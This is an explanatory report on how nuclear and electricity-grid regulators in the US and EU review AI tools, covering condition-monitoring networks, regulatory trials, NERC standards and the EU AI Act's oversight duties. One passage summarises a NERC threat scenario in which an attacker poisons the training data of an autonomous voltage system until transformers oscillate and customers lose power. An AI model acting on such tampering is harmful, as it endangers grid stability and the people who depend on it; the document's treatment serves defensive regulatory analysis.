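This approach avoided tying the approval to software that would soon be out of date, but it left the hardest technical work for later. Anyone reviewing an amendment would have to understand whichever algorithm the plant had picked, and the literature included hundreds of publications. The Tennessee report, meant as a guide to that literature, came out more than five years after the evaluation.

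The NRC report is also relevant to two objections to replacing the periodic test of four pressure channels with a model. The first is that the model could miss a failure in which all the sensors drift together. According to the report, periodic manual calibration can't detect this failure during operation either, so the plant would lose no ability to detect it. Software that also compares different kinds of measurement, such as pressure and flow, can detect it. The second objection is that the model would check a sensor only at its normal reading. A statistical study found this acceptable if the plant allowed for some extra uncertainty.

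Both answers compare the new method with the old one instead of with perfection. A licensee proposing AI could do the same if it knows how often its current method fails.

Reviews continued after the approval in 2000. The Sizewell B plant in England gained permission to use on-line monitoring in 2003–04 and introduced it in stages, according to an interview in Nuclear Engineering International's *The Sizewell B experience*. Even after three operating cycles, the interviewee did not consider the monitoring a direct substitute for calibration. The NRC was still examining individual methods twenty years after accepting the concept. In July 2020, a US company, Analysis and Measurement Services, asked it to review the company's method for calibrating pressure transmitters less often. NRC staff audited the supporting documents and sent the company questions, much as Sandia did in the mock review.

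### The NRC's own pump monitor

NRC staff have also built their own monitor to learn what such tools can and can't do. In *Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring*, Villarreal, Matrachisia and colleagues (2025) trained two neural networks to watch the recirculation pumps of a boiling water reactor. These pumps push water through the core, and the flow affects the reactor's power. All the data came from a training simulator.

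The first network detects that something is wrong. It compresses seven readings, such as reactor power and pump flow, into a smaller set of numbers and then reconstructs the originals from them. The researchers trained it on four hours of normal full-power operation, so it reconstructs normal readings well and unusual ones badly. A large reconstruction error is a sign of a fault. The Tennessee report had covered a neural network of the same general type almost 20 years earlier.

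The second network classifies the fault. It was trained and tested on simulated examples of six faults, each in 500 sizes. It has no category for normal operation, so it always outputs one of the six faults and depends on the first network to filter out normal cases.

At first, the detector raised false alarms on normal data, so the researchers doubled its threshold. In 27 hour-long simulations, the two networks then detected every fault and classified it correctly. Detection took 7.4 seconds on average, though the slowest cases took more than 40.

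Even a perfect score on 27 randomly sampled real faults would show with 95% confidence only that the success rate was at least about 90%. These 27 runs were not a random sample. The second network's data had already included all the fault sizes used, and every fault began suddenly, at full power, in a simulator with cleaner data than a plant. Villarreal and colleagues caution that they do not know how the networks would perform in a real plant.

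Villarreal and colleagues then tried a seventh fault, a leaking heat exchanger tube. The detector could not distinguish the leak from normal operation. When they trained a new version of the second network to recognise the leak as well, it performed worse than the original. They concluded that the seven readings did not contain enough information about the leak. More examples of the same readings would probably not have helped, but one of the other 39 measurements the simulator recorded might have.

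An applicant could answer Sandia's questions about data splitting and test accuracy perfectly and still have a monitor that misses a whole class of fault. So reviewers would also need to ask for a list of the ways the equipment can fail and the sensor that would reveal each failure.

### How much scrutiny does a monitor need?

The pump study is one of five reports on condition monitoring that the NRC's research office published between October 2024 and February 2026. The latest proposes adjusting the depth of review according to four factors, as Iyengar (2026), in *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers*, explained:

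- how much the equipment matters to the plant's risk;
- whether the monitor describes, diagnoses or predicts;
- what happens if it fails;
- how well proven the technology is.

These factors could help the NRC decide which readiness level to require. A new method that predicts failures in an emergency pump might need Level 3 for most qualities, while a proven method that describes the condition of an office air conditioner might need hardly any review.

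The NRC is also working on a possible framework for evaluating machine learning that monitors passive components, which have no moving parts, such as pipes. It would cover autonomy, reliability and explainability. These are research projects, and none of them establishes what the NRC will accept from a licensee.

The first applications may come from new reactors. TerraPower is building a sodium-cooled reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming, and plans to monitor its equipment continuously to satisfy two industry codes. Its chief plant engineer, Steven Unikewicz, told the May meeting that the company hopes eventually to monitor nine units from one place. The NRC concluded from the meeting that it must be ready to assess AI that analyses sensor data and diagnoses the causes of alarms.

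### The first RegLab trial

The International Regulatory Laboratory (RegLab) of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) practised on a similar use of AI. About 30 people from regulators, plant owners, vendors and technology organisations met in Toronto in October 2025, according to OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*. They came from Canada, France, Japan, Korea, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States.

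Their imaginary AI would monitor live data from many sensors and identify abnormal behaviour. It was meant to detect faults early, track the plant's changing risk, schedule maintenance according to risk, and justify running the plant closer to its operating limits. Participants worked through a mock safety case for it over two workshops, but unlike Sandia, they had no working system to examine.

The last purpose is the most demanding. If the AI only adds early warnings, the plant still has its usual alarms and margins when the AI misses something. If the owner reduces a margin because the AI reports that all is well, a mistake by the AI leaves the plant with less protection than its staff believe.

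Operators already make a conventional version of this trade. In the same set of slides as Iyengar, Giancarlo Lenci of Metroscope, a monitoring company, described power increases that the NRC approved in 2024 based on better measurement. Engineers analyse a plant's safety at 102% of its licensed power, partly to allow for measurement error. If the operator can show that the error is smaller, it can raise the plant's power by part of that 2%.

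For such high-stakes uses, RegLab participants insisted on diverse and redundant barriers. They suggested checking the AI's output against fixed rules or a physics model, or using the AI only as a second analysis beside a conventional one. They agreed that explanations matter but concluded that explaining an AI's output is not enough when safety depends heavily on that output. This fits the three regulators' view that safety may have to come from equipment outside the AI. OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* adds that AI systems must offer justifications that people can measure and audit.

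The other main finding was that data has to be representative and well governed as well as plentiful. Participants proposed independent checks of the data, records of where it came from, and tight boundaries to keep the AI from operating outside the conditions it was trained on. They also thought the industry's long experience of assessing human decisions could help it set expectations for AI.

The published accounts describe some unresolved tensions but no open split between regulators and companies. Nuclear News reported that participants thought live access to data on a plant's condition could benefit regulators as well as operators, but worried that it might shift legal responsibility. If the NRC could see the same early warning as the plant's staff and did nothing, the licensee would still be responsible under today's rules, but it might well argue that the NRC had accepted the risk.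 Participants also raised workers' fears of being replaced and of losing their skills.

The report, released in April 2026, recommends that working groups write guidance on good practice, starting with subjects such as how to verify and validate AI and its practical limits. *International Regulatory Sandbox* (Sefta and Smeatham, 2025) explains that a RegLab is not a short cut through existing processes or an endorsement of a technology.

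### AI that acts

An AI that controls equipment would raise problems that none of Sandia's 12 questions covers directly. Suppose the thermometer on the cold trap reads too low. Argonne's software would put a faulty thermometer on its list, and an engineer could check it. An AI controller that relied on that reading might reduce the cooling and cause a real fault, because the sodium would then leave the trap hotter and with more oxygen in it.

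Recorded data can't show whether an AI would do this, because the recording doesn't respond to the AI's actions. The developer would have to test the controller in a simulator or on a real loop, and the reviewer would have to judge whether the simulator responds as the plant would. The reviewer would also need to know how quickly a person could notice a bad action and reverse it.

RegLab has moved some way towards this. Participants in its 2024 pilot discussed human involvement with an AI that sets plant maintenance on its own. In May 2026, about 40 people from eight countries met in Jeju, Korea, to consider AI agents that plan maintenance and improve equipment reliability, either under human supervision or fully autonomously. OECD NEA's *AI and nuclear safety in focus during RegLab Deep Dive Workshop* (2026) promised a public report on the findings. People usually have far longer to catch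 a mistake in a maintenance plan than one made by an AI that moves control rods.

### General-purpose language models

Steinmetz and colleagues scored ChatGPT, running GPT-4, in one of their two worked examples. Its task was to answer nuclear science questions for an analyst who checks compliance with non-proliferation agreements. It reached Level 3 for usability; Level 2 for performance, for bias and robustness, and for safety and security; and Level 1 for transparency.

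Current models are far more capable than GPT-4, but better answers alone would not raise most of these scores. ChatGPT stayed at Level 2 for performance because its test results came from general benchmarks and it gave users no measure of uncertainty. Steinmetz and colleagues knew of only one public set of nuclear science questions, which had 100 items. The transparency score was low because OpenAI does not publish the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A licensee could avoid that problem by using a model with public weights, but it would still have to explain how the model reaches its answers.

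Several of Sandia's questions would be hard to answer for any such model. A licensee that buys access to one can't describe how the developer divided the training data, and may not know whether that data included the licensee's own test questions. Argonne can plot accuracy against temperature or flow, but a model that accepts any sentence has no short list of inputs to vary. The vendor may also replace the model, and the licensee's test results would then describe a system it no longer uses.

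Reviewers may need answers fairly soon. At the May meeting, Jacob Farber of Idaho National Laboratory presented AI models that combine sensor readings with logs and written reports, and an AI assistant that helps engineers find the root cause of a fault. The assistant ranks possible explanations and gives evidence for each, much like Argonne's software. If a language model did the ranking, a reviewer could check the evidence it cited but could not recalculate the ranking by hand.

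## How do NERC and US grid regulators treat AI?

An electric utility in the United States can install an AI tool in its control room without first asking a federal regulator for permission. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit, writes reliability standards for the companies that run the grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves those standards. As of early December 2026, neither appears to have adopted or proposed a standard on AI in control rooms. They have moved much faster on another AI problem, the strain that data centres put on the grid.

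### How a standard is made

NERC's standards were still voluntary in August 2003, when a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Congress responded in 2005 by making the standards mandatory.

The data centre project shows how the process works. It began with a written request for a standard. A NERC committee appointed a drafting team and opened the request for 30 days of comment on 1 April 2026 (NERC, *Large Loads Action Plan*, 2026). In July, FERC directed NERC to file mandatory standards on the subject (Patel, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*, 2026). FERC can order a standard or send back one it dislikes, but it can't write one itself.

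Utilities, generating companies, large customers and other groups then vote on the draft, which normally needs a weighted two-thirds majority. The data centre standards passed in October. They would apply to computing sites that draw at least 50 megawatts and connect at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC's board votes next, and then FERC must approve the standards. NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

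Eight months from request to filing is fast for NERC. Its board had already set up a task force to find ways to write standards as quickly as new risks emerge (NERC, 2025).

Once FERC approves a standard, every "registered entity" that performs the function it covers, such as operating transmission lines, must comply. NERC and six regional bodies monitor compliance, and NERC's *ERO CMEP Implementation Plan* says they decide how closely to monitor each entity based on its characteristics. Fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day.

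The NRC, by contrast, licenses each nuclear plant, and the 50.59 test compares a proposed change with the plant's safety analysis report. A utility has no such document for its grid control room, so it has nothing to amend when it adds an AI tool. NERC does certify the organisations that run the bulk grid before they begin operating, and may review the certification if an organisation replaces its entire control system. Adding one advisory tool would not normally lead to a review.

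### What NERC and its regional bodies have written about AI

NERC has published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations, but neither its white papers nor its guidelines are binding. For example, NERC strongly encourages companies to consider its 2026 guideline on large loads, but it imposes no binding obligations, as Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026) explains.

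Grid operators already see a role for AI in urgent decisions. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a paper by ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, describes machine learning that gives control room staff real-time recommendations. NERC has also been positive about AI. When the Department of Energy asked how AI could help the grid, NERC's *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* focused on the potential benefits for reliability.

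The Texas Reliability Entity (Texas RE), one of the six regional bodies, rates AI as a moderate risk. In a March 2026 talk, Faruk Dziho of Texas RE listed uses such as forecasting demand, inspecting lines with drones, tracking tree growth near lines, and working out how much power a line can carry in current conditions. Dziho also listed risks, including cyberattacks, bad data, algorithm errors and misuse. Dziho recommended explainable models, human review, good data management and fitting AI into NERC's existing framework. He described AI as a tool that does not replace engineers or operators.

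Dziho also built two small models to show what to expect. One predicted hourly demand in Texas with an average error of 480 megawatts, on a system whose demand peaks at 70,000 to 85,000 megawatts. The other classified points on a test network by whether their voltage was likely to stray too far from normal. It got 38 of 45 right, or 84%, but missed five of the 21 at-risk points. An operator who saw only the overall accuracy might not realize that the model had missed almost a quarter of the problems. Dziho presented both models as teaching examples, and the second used a single snapshot of a network, so they are weak evidence of how well commercial tools perform.

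### NERC's study of gaps in its security rules

NERC has looked for AI-related gaps in its rules, but only in its Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which cover cyber and physical security. Its *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (January 2026) includes a scenario in which an attacker tampers with the data used to train an autonomous voltage system. The system then repeatedly raises and lowers the settings of several transformers until the grid becomes unstable and some customers lose power.

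In July 2025, NERC asked the industry to rank security risks, including attacks on AI. Those attacks came 18th in the list of 21 in *CIP Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026), far below supply chain attacks and ransomware. The ranking is weak evidence that the risk is small, because only 88 responses came in, 43 of them suggested that the survey had too many risks to rank, and few control rooms relied on AI at the time.

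The roadmap recommends stronger login checks for remote access, protection for data sent over public networks, and faster work on cloud computing. It doesn't recommend a standard on AI. Its scope also excludes AI that gives bad advice without having been attacked, a more ordinary problem that the NRC's gap assessment did cover.

### Does any standard or order cover AI in control rooms?

FERC approved several sets of standards in early 2026, none of them about AI. In February, FERC (2026) approved standards on the data and models that planners and operators need. In March, FERC's *Order No. 919; Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved changes to 11 security standards to accommodate virtualisation, which lets one physical computer act as several. On the same day, FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) approved a revised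 standard on managing security. AI could run on equipment that these standards cover, but they set no requirements for the quality of its advice.

The data centre standards mention AI as something a customer runs. In *Reliability Compliance Update*, Mali (2026) gave grid operators a list of NERC projects in which AI appears in the definition of a computational load site. According to FERC (2026), NERC planned to file the first of these standards by the end of 2026 and expected to propose more during 2027. They address what happens to the grid when a huge computing site suddenly stops drawing power, which would matter just as much if the site mined cryptocurrency.

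NERC's project on cloud services is more relevant to AI, because many AI tools run on a vendor's computers. The current CIP standards suit equipment that a utility owns and can inspect. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes a parallel "100-series" of standards that NERC is considering, which would be more flexible about cloud and third-party systems. These standards could make it easier to use AI in grid operations, but they would address its security more than its accuracy.

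NERC could still develop a standard on AI. Its *2026-2028 Reliability Standards Development Plan* (2025) allows for technical committees to request new standards as their work continues. Until there is an AI standard, utilities have to apply the general rules.

### Which existing duties apply

NERC requires utilities to staff their real-time operating positions with people who have passed its certification exam. It defines a system operator as "an individual", so an AI can't fill that role, much as it can't hold an NRC operator's licence. But NERC has no equivalent of the NRC's table of minimum crew sizes. If an AI tool let a utility run a control room with three operators instead of four, the utility could do so without NERC's permission, as long as it still met its other duties.

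Another standard, TOP-001, makes the company that operates an area's transmission lines responsible for keeping the area reliable. The company must act itself or instruct others, who generally have to obey unless that would be unsafe, illegal or physically impossible. It must also give its operators the authority to approve planned maintenance of monitoring and assessment equipment. That should let an operator refuse an update to an AI tool during a storm, if the tool is part of that equipment.

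Roughly, the CIP standards cover a computer system if its failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. They cover a model that can open circuit breakers, but not one that plans next month's tree cutting. A model that only advises operators is harder to classify, because a utility could argue that the operator would catch any mistake, while an auditor could reply that operators act on its advice within minutes.

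Covered systems then get a high, medium or low impact rating, based on how they could affect the grid. This rating resembles the consequences-of-failure axis in the nuclear regulators' four-region model. NERC has no equivalent of the model's other axis, autonomy, so an AI that advises and one that acts could get the same rating if they were in the same control centre.

### An AI recommends switching out a line

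Suppose demand is low at two in the morning. A long, lightly loaded line tends to raise the voltage, so operators sometimes switch one out to lower the voltage. Three identical lines together carry 600 megawatts between two areas, and each can safely carry 500. A utility's AI recommends switching one of them out.

The recommendation would raise the load on each remaining line from 200 megawatts to 300, which is within their limit. But operators must also prepare for the next failure. If one of those two lines then failed, the other would have to carry all 600 megawatts, 20% more than its limit. With all three lines in service, the failure of one would leave only 300 megawatts on each of the others. An AI that considered only the voltage and the present flows would miss the risk of overload.

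A certified operator has to decide whether to act on the AI's suggestion, and the reliability coordinator, which oversees a wider region, can overrule the operator. If the operator agrees with the AI and needs someone else to open the breakers, the operator issues an "Operating Instruction", which the other person repeats back. NERC defines this as a command by operating personnel and excludes discussion of possible options. The AI's message is therefore only a suggestion, and a substation crew that received it directly would have no valid instruction to follow. Texas RE's *2026 CMEP IP Update* added poor use of Operating Instructions to the risks that regional auditors prioritise.

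The utility must also assess its system at least every 30 minutes, including what would happen if equipment failed. Conventional software normally does this calculation and should reveal the 600-megawatt problem. But if the operator opened the line just after one assessment, the next might be almost half an hour away, so a careful operator would run the calculation first.

If the line also supplies a nuclear plant with outside power, the utility must also stay within limits it has agreed with the plant's operator. An AI that the NRC has no authority to review could therefore affect a licensee.

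### Who answers for a mistake, and who checks the tool first?

The utility answers to NERC and FERC for a mistake, whether it began with a person or an AI model. The AI's vendor is not normally a registered entity, so the utility would have to recover any losses through its contract with the vendor. The operator might face discipline at work but not a NERC fine.

Bad advice is not in itself a violation, so a utility whose operator rejects it has broken no rule. If the operator accepts the advice and no other line fails that night, probably nobody outside the utility will find out. A violation becomes likely if the assessment shows a possible overload and the utility doesn't act on it.

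Nobody outside the utility has to test the tool's advice before operators start using it. If the tool falls under the CIP standards, the utility must check that installing it doesn't weaken security, and may have to assess the risks of buying from that vendor. Auditors can review the records later, using worksheets that describe the kinds of evidence a company might offer. The worksheets do not require any specific evidence, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter* (2026). A utility could pass such an audit without having measured how often its AI gives bad advice.

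An AI that opened the line itself might get more scrutiny under NERC's standard for "remedial action schemes", which are automatic systems that detect certain conditions and respond, for example by disconnecting a generator or rearranging the network. Before a utility puts a new scheme into service, the reliability coordinator must review its design, and the utility must resolve any problems the coordinator finds. This requirement is the closest equivalent in the grid rules to the NRC's prior review.

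However, the definition may not cover the most autonomous AI, because it refers to schemes that detect "predetermined" conditions. That clearly includes a conventional scheme that opens line A whenever line B fails, but it arguably excludes an AI that responds to combinations of readings nobody listed in advance, even though the AI needs a review more. NERC could remove the doubt by amending the definition, which would be much less work than writing a standard on AI.

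### How this compares with the NRC

| | NRC | NERC and FERC |
|---|---|---|
| Outside review before use | Required if the change needs a licence amendment | None for an advisory tool; the reliability coordinator reviews some automatic schemes |
| Classification by autonomy | Five notional levels, with no requirements attached | None |
| Study of gaps in the rules | October 2024, covering regulations and more than 500 guides | January 2026, covering security standards |
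| Dates | Plan runs to September 2027, with no date for guidance | None for AI in control rooms |

In practice, nuclear and grid rules differ most for an AI that advises operators. At a nuclear plant, such a tool might have to go through the 50.59 test, which leaves a written record for inspectors. But a grid utility doesn't have to write down why it thinks an AI that gives advice on line switching is safe. A tool that only searches maintenance records may escape outside review under either system.

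The NRC has also studied AI much more than NERC has, but neither regulator has yet told companies how accurate a model must be. NERC's speed on data centres suggests that it could write a standard on control room AI fairly quickly if FERC ordered one. But the data centre project addressed an obvious physical problem, and companies can measure a site's power draw more easily than the quality of an AI's advice.

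### Why a lighter approach might be reasonable

The best reason is that operators run the grid to survive the loss of any single major line or generator, so they usually have time to correct a bad switching decision. Most blackouts end within hours or days, whereas a serious nuclear accident can contaminate land for decades.

NERC's standards also specify results. FERC notes that the CIP standards don't name a technology or method and leave each company to decide how to comply. A rule that the grid must survive the loss of a line applies whether a utility uses an AI adviser or a paper manual, and it won't become obsolete when the models change. Reviewing every tool in advance would also be a huge job, since NERC oversees well over a thousand companies.

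NERC's roadmap lists "regulatory lag" as a security risk. In its example, a utility cancels a cloud-based security product because it is waiting for guidance, and an attacker goes unnoticed in the networks of a large company for more than 200 days. Requiring prior approval of AI might delay useful tools in the same way.

### Objections to it

The 2003 blackout is a good argument against treating advisory software as harmless. The alarm system at an Ohio utility stopped working, and for more than an hour the utility's operators didn't realise they were missing warnings as lines failed. The software didn't control any equipment, but the operators relied on it. An AI advisory tool that went wrong without any sign of trouble could mislead operators in a similar way.

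A model can also change after the utility has checked it. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026) points out that a vendor's update can alter the recommendations operators see without changing anything in the baseline that utilities must track under CIP-010, the standard on configuration changes. The point is sound, particularly for a model that runs on the vendor's computers, though Ampyx is a consultancy with an interest in such problems. Even when an update enters the process, CIP-010 mainly requires the utility to check whether it weakens security, so the line-switching tool could pass and still give worse advice than before.

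Many systems get only light protection from the security standards. NERC found that most of the technology that runs the grid now falls outside the high and medium impact categories, which carry the strictest requirements. Soo Jin Kim, a NERC vice president, acknowledged that the operating environment is changing faster than the standards, according to the American Public Power Association.

The most serious objection is that the grid's main safeguard, planning for the loss of one line or sometimes two, assumes that failures are mostly independent. If ten neighbouring utilities used the same vendor's model and it misjudged the same heatwave, each might take a line out of service that the others were counting on, even if they all followed their own procedures correctly. The reliability coordinator might notice the problem in time, unless it used the same model.

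NERC can't judge how likely this is without knowing which utilities use which AI tools. In 2025 it used an alert to collect information from companies about remote access from abroad to grid equipment. It could use another to ask about AI, long before anyone agreed on a standard.

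## How do EU grid regulators treat AI, and how do the three approaches compare?

The European Union (EU) regulates AI on the grid mainly through its AI Act, a general law that also covers areas such as exam marking and border control. From 2 December 2027, anyone who supplies or uses a "high-risk AI system" in electricity supply will have duties on risk management, records, human oversight and accuracy. NERC has no equivalent. But for electricity, the Act applies these duties only to AI that counts as a safety component, and the European Commission's draft guidelines would exclude many tools that only advise operators. So a European grid company may be almost as free as an American one to install an AI that recommends taking a line out of service.

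### Which grid AI is high-risk?

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including critical infrastructure. That entry covers AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating electricity supply. The Act treats these uses as high-risk because a failure could endanger lives on a large scale and disrupt ordinary life, according to its explanatory text, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 55*.

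*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* rewrote the EU's definition of a safety component in July 2026. AI can qualify if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for purposes such as convenience or optimising performance does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

A fire detector in a transformer hall would qualify because its purpose is safety. An AI that opens and closes circuit breakers to reduce energy losses is meant to save money, but it might still qualify if a wrong command could cut power to a hospital.

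The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published two months before the new definition, are narrower. They require the AI to directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, for example by detecting a dangerous condition or triggering a safe stop. AI used only for cybersecurity does not count.

Whether an AI tool is high-risk also depends on who uses it. In the Commission's reading, the entry applies only to companies that a member state has identified as critical under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. Member states had until 17 July 2026 to identify them. The same tool could therefore be high-risk at a national transmission company but not at a small local distributor. Companies don't have to disclose that they are critical, so vendors may not know which of their customers are. The Commission says a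 vendor can choose to meet the high-risk requirements anyway, or a critical customer can demand this in the contract without explaining why.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, which still describes the guidelines as a draft, gives examples for electricity. These would be high-risk:

- cameras, radar and drone systems that protect the perimeter of a site;
- AI that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions, such as grid stability or shutdown procedures.

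These would not:

- forecasts of demand;
- warnings to the control room that an outage may be coming;
- forecasts of imbalances between supply and demand, even though the Commission accepts that a bad one can affect grid stability;
- AI that detects anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check.

### Problems with the draft guidelines

AI that looks for anomalies in grid data appears in both lists. The Commission may have meant to separate tools that support urgent decisions from tools that help a company learn from past operation. But the excluded example also covers anomalies that an operator checks while running the grid, so a vendor could find support for either classification.

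The Commission's reasoning on outage warnings is also weak. It argues that a false warning does not cause an outage, but it overlooks missed warnings, which were the problem at the Ohio utility in 2003.

It is also unclear how much it matters that the infrastructure can run without the AI. The Commission excludes a traffic analysis tool partly because traffic systems can function without it. Yet it includes an AI that detects heavy loads on weak bridges, which it compares to an emergency button because the bridge can be managed without it. Most safety equipment isn't needed until something goes wrong, so checking whether infrastructure can run without an AI does little to show whether that AI is safety equipment.

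The draft also states that human involvement does not affect whether an AI falls within the list of high-risk uses. That seems right, since a vendor could otherwise avoid every duty by adding an "approve" button. But the Commission relies on the operator's role when it excludes outage warnings, which it says only enrich the options in the control room.

Lawyers read the entry differently. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls it a "narrow gateway", while Mondaq's *The EU AI Act* tells energy executives that their AI systems are often high-risk. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the test based on consequences can cover systems that seem unrelated to safety.

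The consultation closed on 23 July 2026, and the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026). The guidelines won't be binding. National authorities will probably follow them, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### What suppliers and grid companies must do

Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops an AI system and sells it, or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer is a company that uses the system. A grid company that builds a tool for its own use is both.

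The provider of a high-risk system has most of the duties. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, write technical documentation, and build in automatic logs and human oversight. The system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the article that makes the provider responsible for meeting these requirements. The provider must also have a quality management system, register the AI and correct any failure to comply.

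Before selling an AI system for electricity, the provider must itself assess whether the system meets the requirements. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, currently involve an outside assessor. The EU therefore requires a formal check before use, which NERC does not, but the company doing the check has the most to gain from a good result.

The Act does not set how accurate a grid model must be. The provider chooses a level that suits the model's purpose and declares it in the instructions. The hardest question, how much accuracy is enough, therefore remains about as open as it is for the NRC and NERC, although a grid company would at least have a written figure to compare with its own experience.

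Deployers must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, as Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* sets out. They must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and stop using it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Employers must also tell affected workers and their representatives before they start using such a system at work, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. If a high-risk system causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the provider must report it within two days of learning of it.

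A grid company can also become a provider by accident. If it sets up a general-purpose assistant to control switching, and this makes the assistant high-risk, the company takes on the provider's duties. From 2 December 2027, the original supplier will have to help by sharing documentation and known ways the system fails, and by giving access for testing. The supplier will be exempt if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. It could say so in its terms of use, so a grid company would be wise to read them first.

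### What Article 14 requires of human oversight

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". This is closer to a binding requirement that varies with an AI's autonomy than anything the NRC or NERC has written. However, the AI Act doesn't define levels of autonomy, so the provider has to judge how much oversight is enough.

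The people in charge must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Stopping safely can take some planning on a grid, because if an operator stops an AI halfway through rearranging several lines, the network may be left in a state that nobody has studied. The provider might have to let the AI finish its current sequence, or have conventional software return the lines to a known arrangement.

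Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action on the grid. An AI could open lines by itself while an operator watched, as long as the operator had a realistic chance to step in.

The provider must also help overseers stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier examine how unevenly the Act divides this responsibility between providers and deployers. The division matters because much of the bias arises in the control room, which the provider does not run. An operator who knows about the bias may still accept a recommendation too readily at the end of a night shift, especially if managers ask questions only when someone overrules the AI. Inserting wrong recommendations during simulator training and counting how many the operators catch would be a better test of oversight, though the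 Act does not specifically require it.

### When the duties start, and who enforces them

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including electricity, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a lift.

The EU cited the delay in technical standards as one of its reasons. A provider that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). In October 2026 they published the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, while the rest were still in development. None of the published material would help a provider show that a grid model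 is accurate enough.

Many tools may be exempt from the duties for years, because the Act will apply to a system already in use on 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Union clarified that this exemption covers a system's type and model, so a vendor that has lawfully supplied one copy before the deadline can keep selling identical copies after it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

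This gives vendors a reason to rush out a first copy and then avoid improving it. It's also unclear whether retraining counts as a significant change in design. A grid model probably needs retraining as solar panels and electric cars alter the flow of power, so if retraining ended the exemption, some companies might keep an outdated model to avoid the paperwork.

Each member state designates the national authority that will enforce the duties, which need not be its energy regulator. The Commission's AI Office supervises many systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, but the 2026 law excludes critical infrastructure from the office's exclusive powers. If a company sold a grid safety system built on its own language model, the national authority would supervise it. For a large company, fines for breaking the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide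 turnover, whichever is higher.

### Does the Act reach nuclear plants?

According to the European Commission's draft, the critical infrastructure entry does not cover AI used as a safety component in nuclear energy production, because the directive that defines critical infrastructure leaves nuclear-specific equipment to other EU law and treaties. The entry could still cover AI in the "electricity components" of a nuclear plant.

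The entry would therefore exclude an AI that controlled a reactor's emergency pump but might cover one that protected the plant's grid connection. The draft does not specify the boundary. The directive refers to the "electricity transmission parts" of nuclear plants, which suggests the switchyard and perhaps the main transformer, but "electricity components" could also include the generator.

Under this entry, a camera guarding a substation fence can be high-risk but an AI helping to cool a reactor is not, which looks odd. This isn't necessarily a gap, since the plant's licence and the national nuclear regulator still govern the reactor. But the AI Act doesn't give EU nuclear regulators ready-made criteria for the systems that matter most. The exclusion applies only to this entry, so the Act's employment rules could still apply if a nuclear plant used AI to choose whom to hire.

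### What the energy bodies contribute

Two European bodies have roles somewhat like those of NERC and FERC. ENTSO-E is the association of Europe's transmission companies, and ACER is the EU agency through which national energy regulators cooperate. ENTSO-E usually drafts technical rules, called network codes, and ACER reviews them. The rules bind grid companies only after the European Commission adopts them, so a report or position paper on AI from either body has no legal force.

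Some binding electricity rules already apply to whatever software a grid company uses. A 2017 Commission regulation on system operation requires transmission companies to prepare for the loss of a line or other major equipment, and to train and certify control room staff before they work unsupervised. Each company certifies its own staff, whereas NERC has a common exam. In 2024, the Commission adopted a network code on cybersecurity for cross-border electricity flows. Like NERC's security standards, the code can help protect an AI from attack but doesn't set a standard for the quality of the AI's advice.

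In 2025, the Commission's energy department also consulted the public on a strategic roadmap for digitalisation and AI in the energy sector. A roadmap can lead to funding or new laws, but doesn't impose any duties itself.

National regulators have started to explain the AI Act. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates electricity, telecoms and other networks, describes the high-risk categories in *High-risk AI systems*. Austria's telecoms and media regulator, RTR, explains how the Act overlaps with the directive on critical entities. These pages are useful to a company classifying its first AI tool, but they are not binding.

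### The line-switching adviser under the Act

Much depends on how the AI that recommends opening one of three lines at night, without checking what happens if another fails, is classified. Its user would probably be a transmission company that the member state had identified as critical, so the dispute would be about whether the tool is a safety component.

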